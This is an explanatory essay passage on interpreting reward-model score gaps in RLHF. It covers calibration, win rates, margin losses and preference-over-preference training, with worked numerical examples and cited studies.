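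A useless model can also have a low calibration error, so calibration is informative only alongside accuracy. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model which always predicts the average rate has an error of zero. On RewardBench 2, a model that gave all four responses the same score would have zero error, because it would predict 25% for each and exactly one in four is correct.

Peng and colleagues report an error of 2.76% for their model and 8.81% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, on a benchmark called RM-Bench. They first converted reward gaps to probabilities by fitting the curve $\sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b)$ to half of the test data. Because $a$ rescales the gaps, the result shows that larger gaps go with more reliable predictions, but not that the original gaps were log-odds. For their own model they clearly were not, since its accuracy was 87% on pairs with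 gaps above 0.2, but a log-odds of 0.2 implies a win rate of only 55%.

Evidence from human choices is less encouraging. *DualEval* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models, checks two reward models against people's votes on prompts from a chatbot arena, leaving out ties. For a public reward model, the higher-scoring response won the human vote in 57% of coding pairs and 71% of mathematics pairs, with other subjects in between. For a proprietary model, the range was 72% to 88%. These figures limit how large the score gaps can be if a model is calibrated. A model that picks the winner 60% of the time can be calibrated only if the win probabilities it predicts for its higher-scoring responses also average 60%. If all its gaps were equal, each would then be about 0.4. A model with that accuracy and typical gaps of 2 would be badly overconfident.

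A reward model can be well calibrated on average and still get individual reward gaps wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 75% chance that the favourite wins in each of 200 pairs. Judges always pick the favourite in half of the pairs and split evenly in the other half. The favourite wins 75% of the time overall, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is wrong for every pair. Calibration alone therefore can't justify saying that one gap is twice another.

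A reward model that predicted the exact win rate for every pair would still not measure how strongly people prefer one response to the other. It would correctly assign very different rewards to two answers about a kettle that differ only in the spelling of "vinegar", because nearly everyone picks the correct spelling, even if they care little about it. It would also correctly assign equal rewards to two eulogies that split a family evenly, even if each relative strongly prefers one.

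### Training with margins

Developers who want gaps to reflect strength can add information about it to the training objective. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), which deals with role-playing dialogue, objects that the usual loss treats all pairs alike and ignores how far apart the responses are in quality. The common remedy is a margin $m$, as in Llama 2. After a judge picks A, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B-m)$$

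so A has to lead by more than $m$ before the model predicts the pick confidently. After a pick of B, the two scores swap places and B has to lead by the margin.

When the training loss includes a margin, differences between scores are no longer the log-odds of choice. Suppose judges pick A over B 75% of the time and every label has a margin of 1. The score gap that minimizes the loss is then 1.78, compared with 1.10 without the margin. Converting 1.78 into a win rate in the usual way gives 86%, which is 11 percentage points too high.

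The information a margin adds depends on its source. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes several. A fixed margin for every pair adds no information about strength of preference. A margin based on ratings adds what the annotator reported, but annotators who agree about which response is better may still give inconsistent ratings. Some methods take the margin from another reward model's scores, which adds no information from annotators beyond the labels used to train that model.

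The margin's position in the formula matters as much as its source. In the earlier group, 60% of judges prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 5, so the average preference favours B by 1.4. The plain loss puts A ahead by 0.41. If everyone reports these strengths accurately and the loss uses them as margins, A is still ahead by 0.32. The push from a single label can never exceed 1, so a judge who cares five times as much has only slightly more influence.

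Chittepu and colleagues also test a loss that multiplies each label's ordinary loss by its strength, which has the same effect as repeating the label. The majority then contributes 0.6 × 1 and the minority 0.4 × 5, so B scores higher by log(2.0/0.6), or 1.2. Two developers with the same ratings could therefore train reward models that rank the two responses in opposite orders. The multiplied loss comes closer to averaging strengths, but it depends heavily on a rating of 5 meaning the same thing from every judge.

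### Comparing comparisons

Chittepu and colleagues propose replacing ratings with a further comparison. An annotator who prefers A to B and C to D also says which preference is stronger. If it is the preference for A, the reward model should satisfy

$$r_A-r_B>r_C-r_D$$

This is the kind of judgement that Suppes and Winet tried to obtain from trades of household appliances. Chittepu and colleagues trace their version to MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds a cardinal scale from qualitative comparisons of differences in attractiveness.

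In training, the weaker preference's gap serves as the margin for the stronger one. If the stronger preference has a gap of 1.7 and the weaker one has a gap of 0.5, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.2)$, or 0.26. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.46. The update changes only the stronger preference's gap. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference, which would contradict the annotator.

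An annotator might compare preferences across prompts, saying that the difference between two pension answers matters more than the difference between two kettle answers. Such labels help to put the two prompts' score gaps in a common unit, which ordinary labels cannot do when judges disagree more about one prompt than the other. They do not fix the constant that can be added to every score for a prompt, because adding 10 to both pension scores does not change the gap between them. To compare one pension answer with one kettle answer, a developer would still need a rejection option or a direct comparison.

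One such label shows only which of two gaps is larger. Many labels together can narrow down the distances. For example, if A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C, then B is in the lower half of the range between A and C. But as in ordinary training, a single label sets no limit on how far apart it pushes the two gaps. Chittepu and colleagues found that the margins could grow without limit and make training unstable, so they capped the margins at a maximum they chose.

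They tested the idea with a version of direct preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, a data set of responses scored by language models. They used the score differences to decide which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the scores. The version that chose comparisons so as to give every preference equal weight predicted about 8 percentage points more of the held-out choices correctly than the best rival method. It ranked the score differences well by size, but its reward gaps were far from proportional to them. The version that chose comparisons at random, which gave more weight to strong preferences, predicted choices less accurately, but its reward gaps matched the score differences best and the resulting language model wrote the best responses. When a language model supplied the comparisons directly, only the quality of the responses improved.

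A method that concentrates on large differences will make more mistakes about small ones, so accuracy figures on a leaderboard can favour a reward model that is worse at measuring strength. No people made these comparisons, so the experiments don't show whether human judges could compare two preferences consistently or would report strength rather than confidence.

### Checks on what a score means

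A developer who wants to state a gap as a win rate should collect repeated labels for a sample of pairs. With 75 labels for a pair and a win rate of 75%, the sampling error is 5 percentage points, which puts the gap between about 0.8 and 1.4. That is precise enough to show that a reward model's prediction of 3 is too large. Having some of the same judges label the pair again on a second occasion also helps to distinguish wavering by individual judges from lasting disagreement between them.

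Before claiming that one reward gap is twice another, a developer needs to test whether log-odds add up. The developer can take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, and collect, say, 100 labels for each pair. If A beats B 75 times and B beats C 75 times, A should beat C about 90 times. If A wins only 80, the log-odds are 1.39 instead of 2.20. The shortfall of 0.81 is about twice its sampling error, which is enough to justify collecting more labels but not to reject the model. Results from a single prompt can be misleading, so the developer should repeat the test on different kinds of prompt.

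Claims about how strongly people prefer one response to another need a second measure besides their choices, and it is most informative for pairs with equal win rates. For example, if a spelling correction and a medical correction each beat the uncorrected response 90% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model that fits those rates gives both pairs the same reward gap. If gaps measured strength of preference, judges asked which correction matters more would have no consistent answer. If nearly all of them chose the medical correction, the equal gaps would be wrong as measures of strength, even if they predicted choices well.

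Developers can avoid much of the confusion by reporting a score gap as a predicted win rate for a named group of judges. If response A scores 1.1 more than response B, they could write that about 75% of the contractors who labelled the training data would pick A when comparing only those two responses and following the helpfulness instructions. If they have checked the prediction, they can add the result, for example that 71 out of 100 contractors picked A. To find out what doctors would pick, they would need to collect comparisons from doctors.
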